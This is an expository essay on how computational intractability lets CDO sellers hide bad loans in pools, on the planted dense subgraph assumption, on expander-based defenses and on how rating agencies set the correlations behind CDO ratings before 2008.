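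Tranching reverses this result. If the pool is large and the assets' remaining risks are mostly independent, the seller does best by pooling the assets, selling a senior tranche and keeping the rest. The senior tranche is easy to sell because its value hardly depends on what the seller knows. Pooling doesn't help if the remaining risks are perfectly correlated.

For instance, suppose that each of 100 mortgages pays $1 million or nothing, and that the bank knows whether the default rate is 10% or 15% but the buyers don't. The whole pool is worth $90 million or $85 million. A tranche with a claim to the first $80 million is worth almost exactly that at a 10% default rate. At 15%, losses reach it about 7% of the time, but they are usually small, and its value falls by only about $150,000. The bank's secret therefore matters far less to a buyer of the senior tranche than to a buyer of the pool.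 (Arora and colleagues, whose example this is, put the chance of full payment at 99.9% even with 15% defaults. That figure is right for 10%, but the slip barely affects the value.)

The seller in DeMarzo's model has a single pool, so he has no choice about where each asset goes. A large bank has enough loans to fill many pools, and it can use what it knows about each loan to decide which pool to put it in.

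### Problems that are easy to set and hard to solve

Anyone can multiply 7,019 by 5,683 on paper and get 39,888,977. Finding the two factors from the product takes much more work by hand, though a computer does it instantly. But no known method could factor the product of two random 500-digit primes in any plausible amount of time. Someone who multiplies two such primes therefore knows something that nobody else can work out from the product, and much of modern cryptography depends on this.

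Computer scientists usually call a problem feasible if a computer can solve it in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. If the time grows with the square of the length, doubling the length quadruples the time. If the time instead doubles with every extra digit, adding 20 digits makes it about a million times longer.

This gap makes it possible to write contracts that buyers can read but not price. Arora and colleagues imagine one containing a 1,000-digit number, which pays out if next January's unemployment rate, rounded to a whole number, is the last digit of one of the number's factors. The seller knows the factors and needs only a forecast of unemployment to price the contract, but even Goldman Sachs could not price it without them. Nobody sells such a contract, but they argue that a seller can hide information in ordinary-looking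 CDOs in much the same way.

### A seller with many pools

In the model, the seller holds N asset classes, which are groups of similar loans, such as loans in New Jersey to borrowers with credit scores in a certain range. In a good class, each loan has a 50% chance of paying. Some classes are lemons, and their loans never pay. Buyers know that the number of lemon classes is between zero and 2n, but only the seller knows how many there are and which ones.

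The seller divides the loans into M pools of D loans each and sells one product on each pool. To keep each pool diverse, he takes its D loans from D different classes.

The pools and classes can be drawn as a network, with one row of points for the pools and another for the classes. A line joins a pool to a class if the pool contains a loan from that class. If the seller fills the pools at random, the lines are scattered evenly. If the seller concentrates the lemons in a few pools, those pools and the lemon classes have unusually many lines between them. The study calls these tampered pools a "booby trap". The buyer can see every point and line, but not which classes are lemons.

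The simplest product in the model is a "binary CDO", which pays a fixed amount if defaults stay within a limit and nothing if they exceed it. A real senior tranche loses money gradually as defaults rise, so the binary version exaggerates the damage. Arora and colleagues defend this simplification by noting that even a small loss can trigger a downgrade, a price collapse and lawsuits. Their main results also cover gradual losses.

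### Six hundred lemons in ten thousand loans

Suppose each pool has 10,000 loans. Without lemons, an average of 5,000 default, with a standard deviation of 50. A product that fails above 5,150 defaults has a margin of three standard deviations and fails about 0.1% of the time.

Now the seller replaces 600 of the good loans, 6% of the total, with lemons. Half of the 600 would have defaulted anyway, so the average number of defaults rises by 300, to 5,300. The limit is now three standard deviations below the average, and the product, which was almost safe before, fails about 99.9% of the time.

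In general, the standard deviation is half the square root of D, so a seller needs only a small multiple of √D lemons to ruin a pool. The share of lemons he needs shrinks as the pool grows. Similarly, if 10,000 voters each toss a coin to choose between two candidates, the margin is usually about 100 votes, so a bloc of a few hundred voters can decide the result.

A larger example shows what the seller gains. He has a million classes of ten loans each, and he fills 1,000 pools with 10,000 loans each. One class in a thousand is a lemon, so 10,000 loans are bad. About 5,000 of these would have paid if they had been good. Each product pays its buyer as much as 4,850 loans would, unless it fails.

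| What the seller does | Products expected to fail | Cost of the lemons to the buyers, in loan payments |
|---|---|---|
| Sells the loans directly | None issued | 5,000 |
| Fills the pools at random | 1.8, compared with 1.3 if there were no lemons | About 2,400 |
| Puts 600 lemons into each of 16 pools | 17 | About 77,000 |

Random pooling halves the cost of the lemons, roughly as DeMarzo's argument would suggest. Tampering raises it to 15 times what it would be if the buyers had bought the loans directly. The seller keeps whatever the loans in a failed product bring in, so he gains what the buyers lose.

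### What a buyer can look for

In random pools, it is almost impossible for any group of classes to appear together in any group of pools as often as lemons do in tampered ones. A buyer with unlimited computing power could therefore test for tampering by checking whether any set of 2n classes is overrepresented in any group of pools, without knowing which classes were lemons. If he found no such cluster, he could buy safely, and if he found one, the seller couldn't plausibly blame chance.

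A real buyer could not complete this search. Even with only 1,000 classes, there are about 6 × 10¹³⁹ ways to choose 100 of them. A computer that checked a billion billion sets per second would need about 10¹¹⁴ years to check them all.

But there may be a shortcut even when an exhaustive search is hopeless. In the example with 16 tampered pools, a simple one works. Two random pools have about 100 classes in common, give or take 10, while two tampered pools have almost 450. A computer can compare all half a million pairs in minutes, so this seller would be caught.

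He would be safer with more lemon classes to choose from. With 10,000, he could still put 600 lemons into each tampered pool, but two such pools would contain mostly different lemons. They would share about 125 classes, and thousands of untampered pairs share that many by chance.

Arora and colleagues also consider more powerful tests. One counts small loops across the whole network, such as two pools that share the same two classes, to detect an excess too small to show in any single pair. Another uses semidefinite programming, an optimization technique, to calculate an upper limit on how dense any cluster could be. If the limit is low enough, the buyer can rule out tampering. A third, by Bhaskara and colleagues, finds clusters whose connections are numerous relative to their size. Each test detects tampering if the seller tampers with enough pools or puts enough lemons into each, so he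 has to limit his tampering enough to escape all of them.

According to the study, rating agencies ran none of these tests and relied on simple simulations. Barak wrote that such simulations would miss a planted cluster, in a comment on Princeton CITP's blog post about the study, *Intractability of Financial Derivatives*. A simulation draws random defaults for loans that the analyst believes to be alike, so a tampered pool looks no worse than any other.

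The tests also require a list of everything in all of the seller's pools. A buyer who sees only the pool he is buying can't run them, because the evidence is in how the pools overlap. In the model everyone has the full list, but buyers before 2008 didn't have it.

### The planted dense subgraph assumption

No one has proved that better tests don't exist. The study assumes it, in the form of a statement about two ways to draw the network:

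- **Random.** Each pool gets D classes at random.
- **Planted.** Someone secretly picks 2n classes and m pools. Each of the m pools gets d of its classes from the secret set and the other D − d at random. The remaining pools get D classes at random, with a small adjustment so that the secret classes don't stand out by appearing more often overall.

Telling these two cases apart is the planted dense subgraph problem. The assumption is that no polynomial-time method does noticeably better than guessing, as long as the network is large and the cluster meets the following conditions. The number of planted lemons per pool, d, must be about √D, which is also roughly what the seller needs to ruin a pool. The number of secret classes, n, must grow faster than √N, and the number of tampered pools, m, must grow faster than √M. The total number of loans, MD, must grow faster than N, and (md²/n)² must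 grow more slowly than MD²/N.

The last condition limits the seller to tampering with about n√(M/N) pools. Up to a constant, md²/n is the extra overlap that one tampered pool has with all the other tampered pools together. The square root of MD²/N is the chance variation in a pool's overlap with all the other pools. The condition requires the extra overlap to stay below this chance variation.

The assumption is stronger than the better-known conjecture that P ≠ NP, which implies that some problems have no polynomial-time solution that works in every case. The Princeton post says that the buyer's problem is NP-complete, meaning that it is one of them. But as Barak noted in his comments, an NP-complete problem may still be easy in most cases, and the seller needs it to be hard for the pools he actually makes. *Technical Perspective*, a commentary published with the study in the computing journal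 *Communications of the ACM*, accepts the assumption as plausible and widely believed but warns that it could be false.

Cryptographers have used a similar assumption, which is one reason to believe this one. Applebaum, Barak and Wigderson proposed an encryption system that assumes planted clusters are hard to find, though its clusters are smaller and it also relies on a second assumption.

Later research on hidden patterns in random data offers more support. Researchers often study "low-degree" tests, which combine only a limited number of the network's lines at a time, for example by counting small loops. According to the survey *Computational Complexity of Statistics* (2025), these tests start to detect a planted dense subgraph, or hidden cluster, at exactly the point where the best known algorithms do. If low-degree tests were always as good as any polynomial-time method, this would nearly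 rule out polynomial-time detection below that point for the kinds of network researchers have analyzed.

But they aren't always as good. *The Polynomial-Time Low-Degree Conjecture is False* (2026) refutes a general version of that claim. Chen and Li (2026), in *Rigorous Low-Degree Implications for Planted Subgraph Detection*, describe a counterexample in which a quick algebraic test finds a hidden structure, built from an error-correcting code, that low-degree tests miss. Chen and Li also prove that in some sparse networks, if low-degree tests fail, no method can detect the hidden pattern after a little noise is added. For networks above a certain density, however, their proof covers only patterns that are close to tree-shaped, which excludes dense clusters.

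The counterexample depends on the algebraic structure of the code, so it doesn't provide a test for tampered pools. But it means that the failure of a large family of tests is weaker evidence for the assumption than it seemed a few years ago. The main evidence is now that nobody has found a polynomial-time method that beats the known limits.

### How much the lemons cost

The study measures the damage by the lemon cost, which is the products' expected payout if there are no lemons minus their expected payout if there are 2n lemon classes and the seller places them to his own advantage. The cost of complexity is the additional lemon cost that arises because buyers can't distinguish tampered pools from random ones.

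The table gives the study's results for each type of product. The numbers in brackets are for N = 1,000,000 classes, M = 100,000 pools, D = 10,000 loans per pool and n = 10,000, and their unit is the full payout of one class. The formulas leave out constants and logarithms, so the numbers are useful for comparing products but not for pricing them.

| Product | Buyer can rule out tampering | Buyer cannot |
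|---|---|---|
| Loans sold directly | n (10,000) | n (10,000) |
| Binary CDOs | nN/(M√D) (1,000) | n√(N/M) (32,000) |
| Tranched CDOs | nN/(MD) (10) | n√(N/(MD)) (320) |
| Binary CDO-squared | Close to 0 | N/4 (250,000) |
| Tranched CDO-squared | Close to 0 | n√(N/(MD)) (320) |

If buyers can rule out tampering, every product reduces the lemon cost, as in DeMarzo's theory. Otherwise, buyers lose more on binary CDOs than they would have lost to lemons by buying the loans directly.

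Tranched CDOs lose much less than binary CDOs because each extra default costs the senior holder only one loan payment. A tampered pool with 5,300 defaults pays 4,700 instead of 4,850, a loss of 3%, whereas a binary CDO would pay nothing. Tranched CDOs therefore protect buyers from most of the lemon cost even if the seller tampers. But tampering makes that cost 32 times as high as it would be with random pools, and the ratio increases as the seller issues more pools.

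The binary CDO-squared has the worst result. Suppose a CDO-squared holds all 1,000 products from the earlier example and pays nothing if ten or more fail. With random pools, fewer than two fail on average, and the chance of ten or more failing is about 1 in 50,000. With 16 tampered pools, the CDO-squared is almost certain to fail, and the buyer then loses everything because of lemons that make up 0.1% of the loans. Comparing pairs of pools would expose that seller, but the study proves that the same thing happens with clusters that escape every known test, provided the market is large enough.

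With tranches at both levels, the damage is no greater than for a set of ordinary tranched CDOs, because one default still can't cost more than one payment. (One of the study's theorems states a different bound for this case, n√(M/N), but its own proof gives the formula in the table.)

These results allow a partial ranking of products by complexity, as measured by the lemon cost, which is how much a buyer could lose because they can't check the product. Counting layers would be a poor measure, because it would rank a bank's shares among the most complex securities whenever the bank held CDO-squareds.

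The model treats loans in different classes as independent, although real mortgages are not. The study shows that its results also hold if defaults follow a Gaussian copula with correlation inside each class. It suggests that buyers could hedge the risk that all classes share.

### What the suspicion costs sellers

So far the buyers have paid full price for tampered pools. If they understand the problem, they will assume that every seller has tampered and offer less. Honest sellers will then get less for their pools, because they can't show that they haven't tampered with them. Nobody knows how to give a short proof that a network contains no dense cluster, and computer scientists doubt that one exists in general.

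Arora and colleagues estimate this cost with DeMarzo's model. The seller values a dollar of assets he keeps at 90 cents, because he has better uses for cash. A tenth of his classes are lemons, but buyers know only that the share is between zero and 20%. Each good class pays $1, so his N classes are worth $0.9N, but buyers can be sure only that they are worth at least $0.8N.

Let f be the true value of what the seller offers and f₀ the lowest value that buyers consider possible. In equilibrium he sells the fraction (f/f₀)⁻¹⁰ at a fair price and keeps the rest as a signal of quality. The exponent is −1/(1 − 0.9), so it depends on how much he prefers cash. He loses 10% of the value of what he keeps, and the table gives this loss as a percentage of N.

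| What he offers | Value assumed in the calculation (f) | Lowest value buyers consider possible (f₀) | Share of the offer sold | Seller's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The assets themselves | 0.9N | 0.8N | 31% | 6.23% |
| The senior tranche of a single CDO | 0.8N | 0.8N | 100% | 1% |
| Many binary CDOs, buyers can rule out tampering | 0.76N | 0.75N | 88% | 2.34% |
| Many binary CDOs, buyers cannot | 0.8N | 0.6N | 6% | 8.54% |
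| Nothing | | | 0% | 9% |

A single CDO almost eliminates the problem. But when there are many CDOs and buyers can't check them, the seller is worse off than if he had never securitized the assets, and nearly as badly off as if he had sold nothing.

The values for many CDOs are illustrative assumptions. The calculation uses the top of the range that buyers consider possible, which would fit a seller with no lemons. In the last of these cases, the range is 0.6N to 0.8N. At its midpoint, the seller would sell 21% of his CDOs and lose 7.5%, which is still worse than selling the assets directly. In the model, he must also offer all the CDOs on the same terms. Arora and colleagues argue, but haven't proved, that he couldn't do better by varying the terms.

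### Detecting tampering after the losses

In the basic model, the buyer has enough information to expose the seller's tampering once loans have defaulted. Every loan in a lemon class defaults, while a good class of ten loans has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of losing all ten, and the chance is even smaller for larger classes. The buyer can therefore identify most of the lemons and see which pools they went into. He can also look at the products that failed. If the limit on defaults is high enough that untampered products almost never fail, nearly all the products that fail will have been tampered with.

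The tampering can stay hidden if both of these clues are weak. In the study's example, the default rate of each good class is between 20% and 80%, and that of each lemon class is between 50% and 80%. Lemons are worse on average, with 65% defaults instead of 50%. But half of the good classes also exceed 50%, so a high default rate doesn't identify a lemon. The limit on defaults must also be tight enough that many untampered products fail.

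Hiding the lemons this way reduces the average number of defaults each one adds to a pool of 10,000 from 0.5 to 0.15, so the seller needs about 2,000 lemons, rather than 600, to raise the average number of defaults by 300. The larger number makes the cluster denser and easier to find before the sale. In a large enough market, the seller can still escape the known tests, because the number of lemons he needs remains a fixed multiple of √D.

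Arora, Barak and colleagues said in a 2010 talk that a cheated buyer seems to have no way to prove his case in court, which they called a "surprising and devastating answer". Their paper, *Computational Intractability and Asymmetric Information in Financial Derivatives*, proves something narrower. It uses a slightly different model, in which the seller adds the lemons to pools of varying size, and it needs a separate assumption that finding the added cluster is hard. In that model, a buyer may well be able to tell that someone has tampered with the pools, because some of them have too many connections, but he can't find out which ones.

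Noticing a cluster is often easier than locating it. *Algorithmic Contiguity from Low-Degree Heuristic II* (2026) examines ordinary networks with large planted clusters, where researchers have conjectured a gap between the two tasks. Before the sale, a buyer only needs to notice a cluster, since he can then refuse to buy. A buyer who seeks compensation for losses may have to show that his own pool was one of those the seller tampered with.

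The same difficulty applies to finding out whether sellers have ever done this. Arora and colleagues expect that it would be hard to confirm from historical data, partly because firms' derivative trades are not on public record. Their study shows that a seller could profit from hidden tampering if the assumption holds, but it provides no evidence that any seller did so before 2008.

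## How far the intractability result reaches, and how pools can be built to resist tampering

The result about tampered pools is asymptotic, meaning it holds once the market is large enough. *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products* claims that most of the effects are already significant when the numbers reach the thousands, but many CDOs held far fewer assets.

In the study's model, a product fails if more than (D + 3√D)/2 of the D loans in its pool default. If about 3√D of the loans are lemons, the average number of defaults reaches this limit and the product has roughly an even chance of failing.

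| Loans in the pool | Product fails above | Lemons for an even chance of failure | Share of the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 65 defaults | 30 | 30% |
| 137 (the average CDO of asset-backed securities) | 86 | 35 | 26% |
| 5,000 (Haldane's figure for an RMBS) | 2,606 | 212 | 4% |
| 10,000 | 5,150 | 300 | 3% |

A seller needs to fill about a quarter of an average CDO with lemons, which may make the tampering easy to find. Suppose he has 1,000 asset classes, of which 50 are lemons, and fills 1,000 pools with 100 loans each. He puts 30 lemons into each of 12 pools. Two tampered pools then share about 23 classes, while two random pools share about 10, give or take 3. Around 20 untampered pairs share 23 or more by chance, but they are scattered across the market. About 40 tampered pairs also do, and they all come from the same 12 pools, so a computer would find them in seconds. The seller wouldn't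 gain much anyway, because tampering raises the expected number of failed products only from about four to about nine.

But tampering can go undetected even in small pools. If 100 of the classes were lemons, two tampered pools would share only about 14 classes, and more than 50,000 pairs of untampered pools would share about as many.

The computer scientist Richard Lipton raised the question of size soon after the study appeared, in *Helping Wall Street Cheat With Theory* (2009). He also suggested that an approximate answer might be good enough and that planted clusters might be easier to find than the hardest ones. Arora replied in the comments that computer scientists believe the approximate versions are intractable too, but conceded that there are probably ways around the problem at moderate sizes.

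### Shared risk and recurring assets

In the comments on Princeton CITP's post, Barak agreed with critics that the study had not examined actual derivatives, but argued that real-world complications should only make the buyer's problem harder. They may make tampering harder to detect, but at least one of them also makes tampering much less powerful.

The 600 lemons that ruin a pool of 10,000 independent loans do far less harm if the loans share economic risk. With the inputs of the earlier copula example (a 5% chance of default and a correlation of 20%), a product that fails if more than 24% of 10,000 loans default has a 1.2% chance of failure. Replacing 600 of the loans with lemons raises that chance to 2.7%. This is a serious deterioration, but in the pool of independent loans the lemons raise the chance of failure from 0.1% to 99.9%.

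Buyers could hedge the shared risk, as the study suggests, but the hedge would have to be very good. If half the loans default on average, even a correlation of 1% makes the default rate of a large pool vary by about four percentage points, which is eight times the variation from chance in individual loans in a pool of 10,000.

The result also requires assets, or classes of similar assets, to appear in many pools. Zuckerman notes that this is common when the assets are credit default swaps. A single mortgage normally belongs to one pool, but the model can still apply to mortgages if the seller has secret information about a whole class, such as all the loans from one region.

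If the seller instead knows which individual loans are bad, the model doesn't apply, but the buyer is no safer. When every loan appears in exactly one pool, the public network looks the same wherever the bad loans are. There is no cluster to find, so even unlimited computing power wouldn't help the buyer.

Another objection is that a seller who can identify the lemons has easier ways to profit. It comes from a reply in *Computational Complexity and Financial Derivatives* (2010), a thread that the user UVAstudent started on a quantitative finance forum. Paulson, for example, bet against the bonds he thought were bad. But a bank that already owns bad loans has to get rid of them, and can do so by hiding them in pools.

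### How secure the conjecture is

*Dense-Subset Break-the-Bank Challenge* (2009), a post on the blog Healthy Algorithms, warns that a clever algorithm could refute the planted dense subgraph assumption at any time.

In fact, a simple algorithm was enough to refute the version it quoted. The October 2009 draft of *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products* put no lower limit on the size of the cluster. Suppose there are a million classes and a million pools of 10,000 loans, and ten of the pools contain the same 300 secret classes. This cluster fits the draft's conditions, but two tampered pools share almost 400 classes, compared with about 100 for two random pools, so comparing pairs exposes it. The 2012 version requires larger clusters with fewer planted lemons per pool, which makes the extra overlap between two pools smaller than the chance variation.

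The blog post also includes a program that generates a test case with 1,000 products and 1,000 assets, so that readers can try to find the cluster. The tampered pools are unintentionally easy to spot, because the program records an asset only once even if it draws that asset twice for a tampered pool. These pools therefore hold about 493 assets on average, while all the others hold exactly 500. This is a flaw in the program, not in the assumption, but a real seller would also have to avoid such traces.

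The low-degree research of 2025 and 2026 has weakened the general case for assumptions of this kind, but it hasn't produced a test that breaks this one. If a better test appears, its effect on the study's conclusions will depend on how far it reduces the number of pools the seller can safely tamper with, since the cost to buyers is proportional to that number. In the earlier example with a million classes and 100,000 pools, undetectable tampering with binary CDOs costs buyers about 32,000, compared with 10,000 if they buy the loans directly. A test that cut the number of such pools to less than a third would make binary CDOs the better choice again, though this threshold is approximate because the formulas leave out constants. In a larger market with more classes per pool, the test would have to improve by more.

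### What happened before 2008

Nobody has tested the theory on historical data. The trading records are missing, and a tester could mistake other errors for tampering. One commenter on Lipton's post asked whether all the buyers together could prove that they had been cheated, since they would collectively receive less than expected. In the earlier example with 16 tampered pools, they would see about 17 failed products out of 1,000 instead of two. But an average default rate of 50.4% instead of 50% would have the same effect without any tampering, and no one can estimate mortgage default rates that precisely.

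Zuckerman, citing Michael Lewis's book *The Big Short*, writes that sellers apparently did pack lemons into CDOs without the buyers' knowledge. The ABACUS case supports this kind of claim, but it is not evidence for hidden clusters, because Goldman's documents disclosed the pool's contents but left out Paulson's role.

### A network with no dense clusters

Even if the theory doesn't explain the crisis, a buyer would prefer pools that nobody can tamper with. Zuckerman proposes that the seller use a published network that provably contains no dense cluster, instead of choosing the network itself. The seller can still decide which asset goes in which position, and the buyer only needs to check that the pools follow the published pattern. A regulator could require this, or sellers could adopt it to attract buyers.

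The network has to be an expander, meaning that any small group of assets is spread over many different pools. If each asset appears in k pools, a group of ℓ assets can reach at most kℓ different pools. In an expander, every group of ℓ assets, up to some maximum size, reaches at least (k − Δ)ℓ different pools, where Δ is small compared with k.

For example, take a million assets and a million pools of 100, so that each asset appears in 100 pools. Let Δ be 10 and suppose there are 50 lemons:

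1. The lemons fill 50 × 100 = 5,000 places in the pools.
2. Wherever the seller puts them, they reach at least 50 × 90 = 4,500 different pools.
3. That leaves at most 500 places to put a second or further lemon into a pool, so at least 4,000 pools contain exactly one lemon.
4. At most 1,000 of the lemons' places are therefore in pools with more than one lemon. Since the seller needs 30 lemons to give a pool of 100 an even chance of failing, he can do this to at most 33 of the million pools.

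A pool with one lemon loses the same expected value whichever lemon it is, so the seller can gain only from the pools that contain several. Let δ be the difference in expected value between a good asset and a lemon. Zuckerman proves that moving the lemons from any arrangement to any other changes the total expected value of a given tranche, added up over all the pools, by at most

2Δℓδ.

Without an expander, the corresponding bound is kℓδ. In the example, with δ at 50 cents per dollar of assets, the bound falls from $2,500 to $500. Dividing the bound by M(b − a) gives it as a share of the tranches' maximum value, where M is the number of pools and each tranche runs from a to b.

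The proof covers any tranche, not just the senior one. It also allows assets to depend on shared factors, such as the economy, and lemons to have some value.

### Why not draw the pools at random?

Most random networks are excellent expanders, but nobody knows a quick way to verify that a particular one is, so the buyer has to trust that the seller drew it fairly. If the seller generates the network from the current time, he can try different times, or number the assets differently, until he gets a result he likes. A 12-day window gives him about a million attempts, one for each second. That won't produce a large cluster, but it may give him a slightly better arrangement than chance would. He could use the digits of π instead, but no one has proved that they make a good network.

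A trusted public authority could supply the random numbers after the seller had fixed his list of assets. Arora and colleagues mention public random numbers as a remedy, and Lipton suggests that the buyer and seller could generate them together. Either method would remove most of the seller's freedom, but a small chance of a bad network would remain. A proven expander eliminates that chance, no matter how often the seller renumbers his assets.

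Arora and colleagues also consider fining a seller if anyone later finds a dense cluster. But a seller who has to satisfy other constraints may create a cluster unknowingly, and a buyer who finds it could then collect the fine. Capping the fine at the product's price doesn't solve this, because whoever knows about the cluster could wait for the results before deciding whether to cancel the sale.

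Their own design changes the payoff instead of the network. If it took many more than √D lemons to shift the payoff, the seller would have to create a denser cluster, which existing tests could find. Their 2010 slides describe such a payoff, a "tree of majorities", as very preliminary.

### The limits of the guarantee

Zuckerman's proof requires most lemons to be alone in their pools, so the average pool must contain less than one lemon. For a CDO with 137 assets, fewer than 0.7% of the assets can be lemons, a limit far too low for the BBB mortgage tranches of 2006. Zuckerman leaves open whether a different kind of network could protect buyers when each asset appears in more pools.

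The networks that can be built have a weaker guarantee than the one in the example. For N assets and M pools, Δ is 2(2k)^α · log_k N · log_k M, and the proof covers at most (ΔM/(8k³))^α lemons, where α can be any number up to 1. With a million assets and 100,000 pools, no choice of k and α improves on the bound of kℓδ for even two lemons. The networks may perform better than the proof guarantees, but the defense, like the attack, has been proven only asymptotically, not at realistic sizes.

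Even a perfect network prevents only the loss from dishonest placement of lemons. The lemons still lower the products' value when an honest seller places them at random. If every asset is a lemon, no rearrangement can make the products worse, so they pass Zuckerman's test perfectly. The network also wouldn't have protected IKB from Paulson, because he influenced which bonds entered the deal rather than how they were spread across pools. CDO-squareds are another open problem.

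### Hard prices without any secrets

In all these models, the buyer has difficulty because the seller knows more. Braverman and Pasricha, in *The computational hardness of pricing compound options*, show that a product can be intractable to price even when everyone has the same information. An option gives its holder the right to buy or sell something at a fixed price on a fixed date, and a compound option is an option to buy or sell another option.

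Suppose a security pays $1 or nothing depending on the results of 50 coin tosses, under a rule everyone knows. Just before the last toss, the holder of a first-layer product may buy two of the securities for 50 cents each. If the security will pay whichever way the coin falls, both it and the product are worth $1. If it will pay on only one side, it is worth 50 cents and the right to buy it is worthless. The second-layer product gives the same right over first-layer products one toss earlier, and so on.

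After 50 layers, the product is worth $1 if the security pays for every possible sequence of tosses, and nothing if there is a single exception, even though that exception has only about a one in 10¹⁵ chance of occurring. Pricing the product therefore requires finding out whether an exception exists, which is NP-hard (at least as hard as any NP-complete problem). Adding options to sell makes the problem PSPACE-hard, which computer scientists believe is harder still.

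Fifty layers are unrealistic, but even a few can take a lot of computation to price. If the pricer can only run scenarios through a model and needs an accuracy of one part in a thousand, three layers take on the order of 10¹⁸ scenarios and four take 10²⁴. A firm that could run 10¹⁵ scenarios per second would need about 17 minutes for three layers and 32 years for four. A firm with a thousandth of that computing power would need 12 days for three, so the faster firm has an advantage without knowing more about the asset.

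Braverman and Pasricha don't claim that typical products are this hard. The difficulty in their examples comes from extreme leverage, which makes very unlikely events matter, and they leave open whether limiting the leverage in contracts would remove the difficulty.

Circular contracts cause a different problem, because sometimes no set of values for them is consistent. A commenter on Princeton CITP's post imagines two contracts and a fund. Contract A pays $10 if the fund is worthless, contract B pays $10 if A pays, and the fund's only asset is B. If the fund is worthless, A pays, so B pays and the fund is worth $10. But if the fund is worth $10, A doesn't pay, so neither does B, and the fund is worthless.

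Zuckerman cites two results about whole financial systems. Schuldenzucker, Seuken and Battiston showed that working out what banks owe each other can become much harder once the banks hold credit default swaps. Hemenway and Khanna proved that it is intractable to estimate how many failures a small shock to a financial system will cause.

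## Relying on ratings, internal models and supervisors

When a tranche yields too little to cover the cost of analyzing it, the buyer has to rely on someone else's analysis, which for most buyers meant a credit rating. Large banks and insurers also had their own risk models, and everyone could hope that supervisors were monitoring the banks.

Many institutions had to use ratings. *The Credit Crisis as a Problem in the Sociology of Knowledge* (MacKenzie, 2011) cites a survey in which 74% of American fund managers had to observe a minimum rating. Banks could hold much less capital against highly rated securities. Ratings also made unfamiliar products easy to compare. A buyer could look at a CDO tranche and a corporate bond with the same grade and choose whichever paid more.

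### How an agency rated a CDO

Griffin and Tang (2009), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, describe the usual procedure:

1. The underwriter designs the CDO. It has free access to the agency's software, so it often knows what ratings to expect before it applies.
2. It sends the agency the planned terms. The pool is often incomplete at this stage, so the analyst works from the assets' expected characteristics.
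3. The analyst assigns each asset a default probability and a recovery rate, and sets the default correlations.
4. A simulation produces the range of possible defaults in the pool. The agency allows AAA securities a certain small chance of default, and the analyst finds the level of defaults that the pool exceeds with just that probability. A AAA tranche has to withstand that level.
5. If the two sides can't agree on the assumptions, the underwriter can pay a small fee to end the contract and try another agency.

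For a CDO of mortgage tranches, the default probabilities in step 3 came from the tranches' existing ratings. The analysts who rated the CDO did not re-examine the mortgages, and the agencies had already turned down Clayton's data on failing loans. Any error in the tranches' ratings therefore carried over into the CDO's rating. Standard & Poor's software used a three-year default rate of 0.49% for BBB asset-backed tranches. According to MacKenzie, 56% of the BBB subprime tranches issued from 2005 to 2007 had defaulted by July 2009.

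The correlations were harder to set. For companies, analysts could estimate them from share prices, past defaults or the prices of tranches on a credit index. Mortgage tranches had no share prices and hardly any defaults, and they had no such index until February 2007. Standard & Poor's used 30% for two tranches backed by the same type of loan, and Moody's used about the same. One of MacKenzie's interviewees said Standard & Poor's chose 30% partly for consistency with the figure it used for two companies in the same industry. It had picked the corporate figure in 2001, partly because it gave similar results to an older rule of thumb. Fitch used 55% for subprime, but it simulated one year at a time, which produced fewer extreme outcomes, so its ratings may have been no stricter.

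A simplified calculation with the copula formula shows how much depended on this number. Suppose a CDO holds a very large number of BBB tranches. Each has a 0.49% chance of defaulting within three years and pays nothing if it defaults. Standard & Poor's assumed a 0.008% chance of default for AAA securities over the same period.

| Correlation between the BBB tranches | Defaults a AAA tranche must withstand | Largest possible AAA share of the CDO |
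|---|---|---|
| 30% | 27% | 73% |
| 50% | 55% | 45% |
| 80% | 96% | 4% |

The first row is close to real deals, whose AAA tranches attached at about 25% on average. One of MacKenzie's interviewees said that a correlation of 50% would have made CDOs of BBB mortgage tranches unprofitable to create.

### Between two groups of specialists

MacKenzie blames the low correlation largely on how the agencies divided the work. The group that rated mortgage securities knew about lending, but its methods had no explicit measure of correlation. Another group rated CDOs with models designed for corporate debt and treated mortgage tranches as if they were corporate bonds.

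The analogy was misleading. Much of the risk of a corporate bond is specific to the company, so pooling many bonds removes it. The loans behind a mortgage tranche are already diversified, so pooling the tranches removes little more. The first group gave the tranche credit for diversification, and the second group gave the CDO credit for it again.

In about 2006, some CDO specialists at one agency checked the correlation out of curiosity. They simulated losses on pools of mortgages, recorded which BBB tranches failed together, and got a correlation of about 80%. In the simplified calculation, that leaves almost no room for a AAA tranche. But the specialists weren't responsible for rating these CDOs and knew their method was crude, so they never wrote up the result. Goldman Sachs began to model CDOs in a similar way at about the same time, and its results also seem to have been much more pessimistic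 than the standard ones.

The agencies did look through to the underlying assets when they rated CDO-squareds on corporate debt. These products stayed within the CDO group, which merged the inner pools and simulated all the companies together. The resulting ratings made the products less profitable, and the market stayed small. MacKenzie takes this as evidence that the division of labor mattered as well as the pursuit of fees, since the agencies earned fees on both products. But the comparison isn't quite fair, because a corporate CDO-squared depends on roughly a thousand companies at most, while a CDO of mortgage tranches can depend on hundreds of thousands of loans. MacKenzie's interviewees thought a full analysis of those loans was still not practical.

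The choice of a 30% correlation does not look like an obvious favor to issuers either. In 2001, subprime mortgages typically made up only 30% to 40% of the pool, so the correlation between different types of loan mattered at least as much, and Standard & Poor's was stricter about that correlation than it was for companies. One estimate from losses between 1995 and 2002 put the correlation between mortgage pools at only 6%, so 30% could seem cautious. But by 2004 subprime commonly made up three quarters or more of the pool, and the agency kept using 30%.

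### Ratings above the agency's own model

The agencies did not always follow their models. Griffin and Tang obtained one agency's data on 916 CDOs issued from 1997 to 2007 and compared the share of each deal that could be rated AAA under the agency's model with the share the agency actually rated AAA. The actual share was larger in 84% of the deals, and the average difference across all the deals was 12.1 percentage points.

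The increases were largest for deals where the model allowed the smallest AAA share. In the lowest fifth, the model allowed 42.6% of the CDO to be AAA, and the agency added another 26.8 percentage points. In the highest fifth, the model allowed about 85%, and the agency added almost nothing. As a result, CDOs with very different pools had AAA tranches of similar size.

Griffin and Tang found that the manager's experience, insurance and similar features did not explain the increases. An agency could have had good reason to depart from its model if an analyst knew that a manager was skilled or that a deal had extra protection the model left out. But the larger the increase, the more likely the CDO was to be downgraded by July 2009. If the increases had reflected sound judgment, the deals that got them should have done no worse than the others.

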